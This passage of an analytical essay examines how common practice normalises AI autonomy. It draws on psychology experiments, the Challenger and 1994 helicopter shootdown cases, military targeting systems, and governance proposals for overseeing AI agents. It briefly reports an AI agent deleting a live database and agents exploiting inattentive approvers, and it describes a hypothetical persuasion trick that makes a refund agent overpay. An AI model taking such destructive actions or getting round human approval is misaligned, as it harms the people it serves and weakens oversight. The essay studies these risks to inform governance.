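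A further experiment tested cause and effect with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 pictures of stagnars for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one hunted. The researchers varied the typical length and the best length, then asked some participants to adjust a slider until the stagnar looked normal. Both lengths affected where people set the slider, but together they explained only 15 per cent of the variation.

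If the same holds for AI, people's idea of a normal level of autonomy should rise as more armies or firms stop requiring a person to approve each step, but it should lag behind actual use as long as people think a person ought to decide. People can also call something normal without approving of it. Bear and Knobe's participants guessed that about 28 per cent of middle-school pupils are bullied and put the normal figure at 27 per cent, but their ideal was 2 per cent. Bear and Knobe did not test whether learning that something is normal makes people think it ideal, an effect the theory of practice depends on.

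### Common and moral

Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, came closer to testing that step. In nine experiments, they varied how common altruistic and selfish choices were. Participants judged both kinds of choice as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. In computer simulations where everyone judged this way, moral norms stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly. Lindström said the effect could explain why moral attitudes change over time (Karolinska Institutet, 2017).

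Later studies suggest that learning an act is common mostly changes what people think *others* believe about it. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024), participants read short scenarios, such as someone cheating on a test or stealing a colleague's lunch. They rated each act, answered trivia questions as a distraction, and rated the act again after learning that either 20 or 80 per cent of people in the scenario did it. The table combines five studies with about 2,270 participants and covers only the disagreeable acts. It shows changes in ratings, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

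| What participants rated | Change after hearing that 80% do it | Change after hearing that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they are to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

So people who hear that an act is common conclude that others approve of it, but their own views hardly change. This could still be enough to protect a practice. Suppose every officer in a unit dislikes approving targets in 20 seconds, but each takes the others' speed as a sign that they see nothing wrong with it. Nobody objects, so a newcomer would reasonably conclude that the unit has accepted the practice, and could mistake what Hart calls a habit for a rule.

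The type of act mattered too. Participants became slightly more lenient about unfair acts and breaches of convention, such as talking in a library, when told these were common. They did not become more lenient about harmful acts and, if anything, judged them a little more harshly the second time, whichever figure they had heard. One could guess that wide use will make people more accepting of an agent that edits files without asking, but will do much less to make them accept a weapon that picks its own human target. Open approval today roughly follows this pattern, though the difference in what can go wrong would also explain it.

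The studies disagree about people's own views, but less than it first appears. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people automatically associate "common" with "moral", and that information about how frequent a behaviour was influenced participants' own moral judgements. In each of the five later studies, people who heard "80 per cent" were also more lenient in their own judgement than people who heard "20 per cent", but only by 1.4 to 6.2 points on a 100-point scale. The gap in how much approval they expected from others was 24 to 30 points. The effect on people's own morality therefore seems real but small, and some of it comes from thinking worse of what is rare.

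Whether people accept a common behaviour also depends on who engages in it. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that people judged behaviour more moral the more common it was in their own group, and that its frequency in other groups had a significantly weaker effect. This suggests that Russia's use of drones that choose their own targets would do little to convince Ukrainians that such drones are right, even if it convinces them that the drones are necessary.

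Outside the laboratory, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common a behaviour is and how appropriate people consider it, across 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. But people also avoid doing what others disapprove of, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the behaviour became common or accepted first. People can also join in without approving. In the experiments in *Who Doesn’t?*, people who thought corruption was more frequent behaved more corruptly in a game, possibly without approving of corruption any more than before.

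### How "is" turns into "ought"

*Bias in Explanation Underlies "Is"-to-"Ought" Inferences* (Tworek and Cimpian, 2016) offers a reason why people infer that common things are good. When asked why we give roses on Valentine's Day, most people first think of the beauty of the roses themselves. The better answer, according to the paper, is that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. The first explanation makes the custom seem inevitable and therefore right, while the second shows that it could easily have been different.

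In the first of five studies, 122 adults read factual passages about common American habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and said whether things should be that way. Those who preferred explanations of the first kind were more likely to say yes, with a correlation of 0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. A later study with 267 adults tested for a causal link. Participants who had first read explanations based on history and marketing gave an average rating of 5.45 on a nine-point scale of how far current habits are as they should be, compared with 5.78 for the others. The effect was small (0.27 standard deviations), but it also appeared in a study of 48 children aged four to seven.

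Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) includes it among 138 studies that students tried to replicate. One student replication of the first study, with 74 participants, found a correlation of only 0.18, which was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out the original figure. Another, with 103 participants, confirmed the main result of the second study, that people who favour such explanations more strongly also tend to approve more of typical behaviour, but not of atypical behaviour. Tworek and Cimpian themselves report that this result disappeared when the typical behaviours were not much more common than the atypical ones. People can evidently disapprove of a common habit, since participants in the 74-person replication rated driving to work only 4 out of 9 on average,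 although they had just read that 88 per cent of Americans do it.

If the explanation is right, people's acceptance of a level of autonomy depends partly on whether they can see where it came from. A developer who knows that Anthropic changed a default setting on 14 August 2026 can trace her agent's no longer asking permission to that change. One who started in October may simply think that agents work unattended by nature. This would help explain why, as Bode and Huelss expect, small, unannounced steps are more likely to gain acceptance than a minister's decision. But nobody seems to have tested the explanation on any AI system, and findings about pizza and roses may not apply to missile launches.

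### Surveys about weapons and agents

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments with the US public. Respondents were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to support using the weapons if this would protect American forces.

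This is the closest thing to a direct test, but it measures support for a policy rather than moral acceptance. Respondents heard about possible enemies, which gave them a reason to want the weapons whatever their moral views. Someone who supports building a weapon because a rival has one may still consider it wrong, as Ukrainian commanders may do with self-guided drones. A better test would describe the conduct of friendly countries that pose no threat, and ask respondents separately whether the weapons are morally right and whether their own country needs them.

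Repeated polls don't show growing acceptance either. Ipsos surveys for the campaign against these weapons found 56 per cent opposed in 2017 and 61 per cent in both 2018 and around the end of 2020. The set of countries changed between surveys, and all three came before the drones that now fly in Ukraine. Like the polls on drone strikes, these surveys can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

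There seems to be no published experiment on agents that write code, spend money or use accounts in which some people learn that most users have stopped approving each step and others learn that few have. Usage records can't replace such an experiment, because cautious users may have dropped out of them.

### Challenger

Sociologists have studied the same question inside organisations, mostly by tracing the causes of accidents. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had known for years that the rings were being damaged. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules but had come to regard the damage as an acceptable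 risk, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". The usual explanation had been that managers knowingly broke the rules under pressure to launch.

The design did not allow for hot gas to reach the rings at all. When a shuttle returned in November 1981 with a partly eroded ring, the engineers recognised this as a deviation. They then went through a sequence that Vaughan found again and again:

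1. A flight or test produces a sign of danger.
2. The engineers officially acknowledge that the risk may have increased.
3. They analyse and test the problem.
4. They conclude that the risk is acceptable, and record the reasons.
5. The shuttle flies again, usually without serious trouble.

The first decision was defensible, because tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and a second ring sat behind it. But that decision became the starting point for the next one. After more erosion, the engineers stopped asking why gas was reaching the rings and asked only whether the damage was within the range they had already accepted. By 1985 damage was frequent, and on one flight gas burned through a first ring and reached the second. NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

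The night before the last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying in temperatures well below those of any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their data, which did not show a clear link between cold and damage, and the company's managers reversed the advice. The engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, because years of successful flights had made flying the normal choice.

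The Israeli army's use of Lavender resembles this in one respect, if the officers' account is right. The army measured the error rate and accepted it, and after that it expected some wrong names and no longer treated them as a reason to stop.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The weather was clear, and an American radar plane was controlling the area. Scott Snook, a former US Army officer who studies organisations, examined the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and found no single failure large enough to explain it. He blamed "practical drift", in which what people do slowly moves away from the written procedure.

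The planners of the operation had written strict rules for a crowded and dangerous sky where every unit depended on the others. Fighters had to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, and every aircraft had to switch to a different identification code when it crossed from Turkey into Iraq. In practice, the helicopters and fighters seldom met. The helicopters flew low, often at short notice, and by custom they entered without waiting for the fighters' search. Their crews also kept using the Turkish code inside Iraq. The controllers on the radar plane had got used to paying helicopters little attention. Each of these habits suited the unit that had it, and for nearly three years nothing went wrong.

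On the day of the accident the units did depend on each other, and each assumed that the rest were following the original rules. The fighter pilots believed that no friendly aircraft could be in the zone before them. They queried the helicopters electronically but got no reply on the code they expected, and on a quick visual pass they mistook the helicopters for Soviet-made Hinds. The controllers, who had spoken to the helicopters earlier, did not warn the fighter pilots.

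NASA's engineers knew that the shuttle's rings were not behaving as designed, and they changed the official standard to match how the rings did behave. The evidence was in the files, but the engineers came to interpret it differently. In the case of the helicopters in Iraq, the official standard stayed the same while local routines moved away from it, and hardly anyone could see the whole gap. An inspector who read only the documents would have missed this gap, although the same method would have uncovered the shuttle's problem.

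Something like both has happened with coding agents. Claude Code's default originally relied on users to approve actions carefully, but users drifted away from doing so, much as Snook describes. Anthropic then changed the default, which brought the rule into line with what users were already doing.

Both books describe the process convincingly, but neither shows how often it happens, because Vaughan and Snook started from disasters. Nobody would have written a book about an organisation whose routines drifted harmlessly, or whose engineers stopped in time. The acceptance they found was also confined to insiders. The public had never heard of the damaged seals, and when it did, NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. The agency's habits were harder to change. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, its managers had come to treat pieces of foam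 hitting the shuttle as a maintenance problem, and the investigators drew on Vaughan's work to explain why.

### Huelss on what machines make normal

Vaughan's engineers still looked at the damaged rings themselves. In *Norms Are What Machines Make of Them* (2020), Hendrik Huelss, Bode's co-author, considers what happens when people see a situation only after software has sorted it. He borrows the French philosopher Michel Foucault's distinction between standards set before anyone measures what is normal and standards derived from those measurements. An army that drills recruits starts with a model of the good soldier and trains people to match it. A health office fighting smallpox uses statistics to work out the usual death rate for each age and place, then acts where the rate is unusually high.

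Huelss argues that autonomous weapons work in the second way. The software sorts patterns in sensor data into ordinary and suspicious ones, and the operator responds to the result. Nobody has to argue about who is a legitimate target, because the sorting has already settled much of that question. A procedural norm about what counts as suspicious tends to replace a political decision about when and why to use force.

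Bear and Knobe's results suggest another danger in systems such as SKYNET, an American program that searched phone records for unusual behaviour. Software can calculate only what is usual in its data, but people also take "normal" to mean acceptable. An analyst who learns that a man's movements are abnormal may therefore assume, without noticing the shift in meaning, that he is up to no good.

This is an argument about how norms could form, and Huelss did not observe operators or measure their judgements. The argument also slightly overstates the machine's role. According to the officers, commanders chose Lavender's threshold and moved it, so people were still deciding how suspicious someone had to be to become a target. They made that decision for thousands of targets at once, through what looked like a technical setting.

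### How much of this is about AI

The evidence that people come to accept what is common is strongest inside organisations. Challenger and the Iraq shootdown show how a routine can become the standard by which competent people judge their work, and there is some direct evidence that this happens with AI. Some developers admit they have grown less careful about permission requests, though this does not mean they think carelessness is right. The Patriot case goes further, because the US Army came to treat trust in the system as part of the job and trained crews accordingly.

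The evidence about people outside the organisation comes from experiments on other topics. These experiments make it likely that people who hear that unsupervised AI is common will assume that others approve of it. They give much less reason to expect people to approve of it themselves, and the least reason where it can kill someone. The experiments also last minutes, while the theory is about years, and a small effect does not necessarily grow with time. Most governments banned landmines, for example, after people had lived with them for generations.

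An experiment on AI would also have to separate the effect of commonness from the effect of evidence about safety, a problem that hardly arises with library manners. If 80 per cent of hospitals let an agent order medicines without a doctor's approval, that is some evidence that the agent is safe, and a sensible person might view the practice more favourably for that reason alone. A researcher could separate the two effects by telling all participants the same error rate and varying only how many hospitals they are told use the agent. If approval still rose with the number of hospitals, commonness itself would be causing the rise.

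## Proposals for choosing the level deliberately

People disagree about whether common practice should shape what they accept, even if it does. Some political scientists think practice should come before rules, because nobody knows enough about a new technology at the start to write good ones. Critics reply that by the time people know enough, a rule may come too late to change much.

### Should practice come first?

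The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic case for small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom thought nobody could solve a complicated problem the way textbooks advised, by listing their goals, comparing every possible policy and choosing the best. Officials instead compared a few policies that differed slightly from the current one, tried one and adjusted it, and he thought they were right to. An official who takes a short step already has evidence from similar steps, doesn't have to predict far ahead and can often correct a mistake fairly quickly.

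The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended this reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to requiring people to prove something safe before trying it, which he called "trial without error". The same activity often brings both danger and safety. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run, but regular running lowers the risk the rest of the time. A similar argument applies against early rules for coding agents. A legislator writing in early 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command, without knowing how often tired users approve dangerous ones.

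The best-known opposing argument comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time anyone understood what exhaust fumes did, people had rearranged cities around the car.

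Collingridge wanted governments to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct, rather than to forecast better. This puts him closer to Lindblom and Wildavsky than his dilemma suggests. Letting practice lead makes sense if people can notice a mistake soon, repair the harm and still go back. These conditions hold when a coding agent deletes a file that has a backup, but not when an air strike targets a man whom Lavender listed by mistake.

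For an early rule to work, somebody must foresee the harm well enough to write a rule that prevents it, as diplomats did with blinding lasers, and must be able to amend the rule if they guessed wrong. But Lindblom himself admitted that officials who move in small steps may overlook an excellent policy because it isn't close to the one they have. For example, a company that gradually goes from 40 permission prompts to none may never consider having three good ones.

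### Changing practice from below

AutoPractices, a European research project led by Ingvild Bode, applies the theory that practices make norms. CORDIS's *Enhancing human agency in weapon systems integrating AI technologies* explains that, if so, armed forces and developers can make a better norm by changing their practices, without waiting for a treaty.

*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), the project's map of practices, draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 47 people, including soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners. It sorts their suggestions into eight themes and nine stages of a military system's life. It aims to preserve human agency, which the project defines as being able to understand a system and foresee its effects, decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. An officer who has 20 seconds per target does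 not have enough time to decide, regardless of what information is on the screen.

Many of the suggestions concern decisions made long before anyone fires a weapon:

- **Design:** Operators help to design the screen, and engineers give them a way to compare the software's output with other intelligence.
- **Buying:** The contract lets the army demand changes at no extra cost if the system's behaviour drifts and weakens human control. If people cannot understand or predict the system, the army does not buy it.
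- **Testing:** Testers examine how people and the software work together, including in ambiguous situations.
- **Training:** Operators learn about automation bias and practise overriding the system or switching it off. Commanders, developers and political leaders need training as well.
- **Political limits:** Leaders settle who may activate the system and where, and may forbid its use against people.
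- **Use:** Commanders slow the pace so that operators have time to question a result.
- **Review:** After using the system, the army checks how it performed and then keeps, changes or retires it.

Under this approach, each army decides its own level of autonomy, based on tests, audits and operators' reports. The map is unusually clear about how the level could come down again. Besides the review after use, it suggests limiting how long a system may serve before it must be retested.

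It is less clear why an army would follow these suggestions. The theory holds that routines spread because they are fast and effective, whereas "tactical patience", as one participant called it, takes time. The map also allows a rapid process against fast incoming threats, which is how air defence crews became supervisors. The suggestions are expert opinion, and the project did not test whether operators who follow them catch more mistakes. Speaking in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) singled out two measures: channels for questioning the software's output and consistent records. She acknowledged that the first depends on an organisation open to feedback. The Patriot crews' superiors were not open to it in 1992, when they ignored an expert's written warning.

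### Monitoring after release

Anthropic would leave the level of autonomy mostly to companies and their users. Based on its February 2026 study of users, it advises developers to monitor how people use agents after release and to train models to recognise their own uncertainty. It also wants products to show users what an agent is doing and give them a simple way to redirect it. It thinks policymakers should ask whether people "are in a position to effectively monitor and intervene", rather than prescribe forms of oversight such as approval of every action.

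The case for monitoring is good. An agent's autonomy depends on the model, the product and the user together, so no test before release can fully reveal it. This is close to Wildavsky's view that people learn about a danger by dealing with it.

Requiring approval for every action is the easiest rule to argue against. A legislator could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. This would probably be a light burden, since only 0.8 per cent of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Users should also tire less of prompts that appear so rarely. That 0.8 per cent still amounts to about 8,000 actions, such as emails to customers, and monitoring helps least with these because the email has already been sent by the time anyone notices a problem. The share could be much higher outside software, which supplied nearly half the sample.

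The monitoring also has a large gap because Anthropic sees only single actions by other companies' agents. It can tell that an agent sent an email, but perhaps not that the email was the last of 300 sent by mistake. In its recommendations, Anthropic also does not name any result that should lead a company to require approval again. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026), it acknowledged that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want.

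### Certificates for autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body should certify how autonomous an agent is. They treat autonomy as a design decision, since even a very capable agent can stop and ask before each action. Their five levels describe what is left for the user to do:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
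2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

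To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent never exceeds a given level. The certifying body could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a private company. It would run its own tests and then certify a maximum level for the agent with its particular model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor update could go through faster. The renewal requirement would catch some of the small steps that are a concern under the theory of practice, such as giving an agent write access to a database.

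The testing method is the weakest part. Testers would first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add increasing amounts of human help until it reached a chosen pass mark. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. This works for an agent that stops and waits for approval, because it can't finish alone. But an agent that never asks for approval and often fails would also miss the pass mark, and could receive a low autonomy rating just because it performs poorly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy, so two certifying bodies might rate the same agent differently.

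A certificate also doesn't establish whether the level is suitable. It could show that an agent asks before consequential actions, but a hospital or a legislature would still have to decide whether that is enough for prescribing drugs. Feng and colleagues recognise that a bored approver may agree to everything, and that an agent with bad aims might exploit this. They describe how a developer renews a certificate but not how the issuer would withdraw one after an accident, as California can with a driving permit.

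### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched a government framework for AI agents in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

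IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks a company to set limits before it releases an agent, based on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. It recommends that people approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and that the company enforce its limits through access controls where it can, rather than only instructing the agent. Replit learned the need for such controls when its agent deleted a live database.

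Dayos, a software company that IMDA uses as an example, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a selection of the requests the agent handled alone.

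IMDA also wants companies to check whether the people who approve an agent's actions are really reviewing them. Reviewers who rarely overrule the agent or answer very quickly may be approving actions without looking. But a low refusal rate could equally mean that the agent is good, so a company would need to insert some deliberate errors to tell the difference.

The company itself decides the level and judges the evidence. It should review changes when the agent behaves strangely or performs worse, and IMDA suggests that a change in autonomy may call for a full review. In the examples, though, companies mostly anticipate giving agents more freedom. Dayos will reconsider automating some of its riskiest tasks as safeguards improve, and Stability Solutions expects its employees will no longer need to vet messages to its public agent. IMDA wrote the framework with leading companies and drew on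 their current best practices, so the framework partly turns existing practice into official advice.

### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four parts of the proposed agreement. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Fourth, AI should serve good purposes and be kept from criminals and other bad actors.

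The main worry in *Burnham* (Self, 2026) is AI that improves itself without human direction, where Collingridge's dilemma is especially severe. It quotes a letter to Self in which Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, trial and error could fail because people would see the mistake too late to correct it. The letter also expressed a high degree of uncertainty, and Lindblom would have asked how anyone could write a good rule for a danger so poorly understood.

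Governments would choose the standard, using developers' disclosures and independent tests as evidence. But a person can be able to "step in" while only supervising a system, without approving each step, and Burnham did not specify how much time or information that person needs. A navy could claim that Phalanx already meets the standard in automatic mode, because a sailor can switch it off. There is also no procedure yet for reducing a system's autonomy. The AI Security Institute promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which could fill some of these gaps. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, and the weapons conference in Geneva ended nine days before Burnham spoke without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

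### Refunds under $100

A small commercial decision shows how much the proposals differ. Suppose that each week a retailer's AI customer-service agent proposes 1,000 refunds of under $100, and an employee reviews each one before it is issued. The employee spends two minutes on each refund, or about 33 hours a week, and refuses 20 of them, averaging $40 each. The retailer wants to stop requiring approval for these refunds but keep requiring it for larger ones.

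At $25 an hour, checking costs about $830 a week and saves $800 in bad refunds. These amounts are nearly equal, so the company might drop approval just to pay customers faster. But the $800 is an average, and the losses could be much larger. If someone finds a story that always persuades the agent to pay and posts it online, 500 people could claim $99 each overnight. The company would lose $49,500, even though every refund was below the $100 limit.

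The table shows what each proposal would ask of the retailer. AutoPractices is about weapons, so its row applies the same ideas by analogy.

| Proposal | Before dropping approval | Afterwards | What could bring approval back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPractices | Involve the employees who approve refunds in setting limits and testing the agent | Keep records and let staff challenge the agent's decisions | A review after use, or a deadline for new tests |
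| Anthropic | No required form of approval | Monitor refunds, have the agent ask when unsure, and let staff intervene | The company's own judgement |
| Feng and colleagues | Renew the certificate if the agent's instructions or tools change | Keep the agent at or below its certified level | A failed renewal |
| IMDA | Assess the possible harm, enforce the limit in the payment system and review the change | Monitor payments, audit decisions and set alerts | A new review after odd behaviour or worse results |
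| Manchester Compact | Probably nothing | Be able to notice a failure and step in | Not yet specified |

The certificate might not reflect the change. When an agent needs approval for every refund, its user is already an approver, which is level 4. If it needs approval only for refunds of $100 or more, the user is arguably still an approver, so the retailer could later raise the limit to $200 or $500 without changing the agent's level.

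Singapore's framework is more demanding but ambiguous. IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint. Elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments "above a predefined amount", without suggesting an amount. A retailer could cite the second passage to justify almost any limit. The framework also warns that an agent offering refunds to settle complaints may conflict with another agent that blocks large refunds to protect revenue. The retailer could use such a second agent to enforce a daily cap on total refunds, which would have stopped the overnight losses.

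Small refunds are reasonable to experiment with, because a cap limits the damage and nobody gets hurt. But wrongly paid refunds are hard to notice, because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them but hardly ever report receiving money by mistake. The retailer could therefore keep requiring an employee's approval for one small refund in 20, chosen at random, which would mean 50 a week and less than two hours' work. If 2 per cent of refunds are still bad, an equally careful employee should refuse about 13 of the 650 checked in 13 weeks. If she refuses 26, the agent has probably become worse. After only four weeks, the same doubling would be from four refusals to eight, which could more easily be chance.

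The retailer should decide before the trial how many refusals would end it. It could also let the agent's permission to act without approval expire after 13 weeks unless a manager renews it based on the evidence. Returning to human approval would work only if the retailer still employs people who know how to judge a refund.
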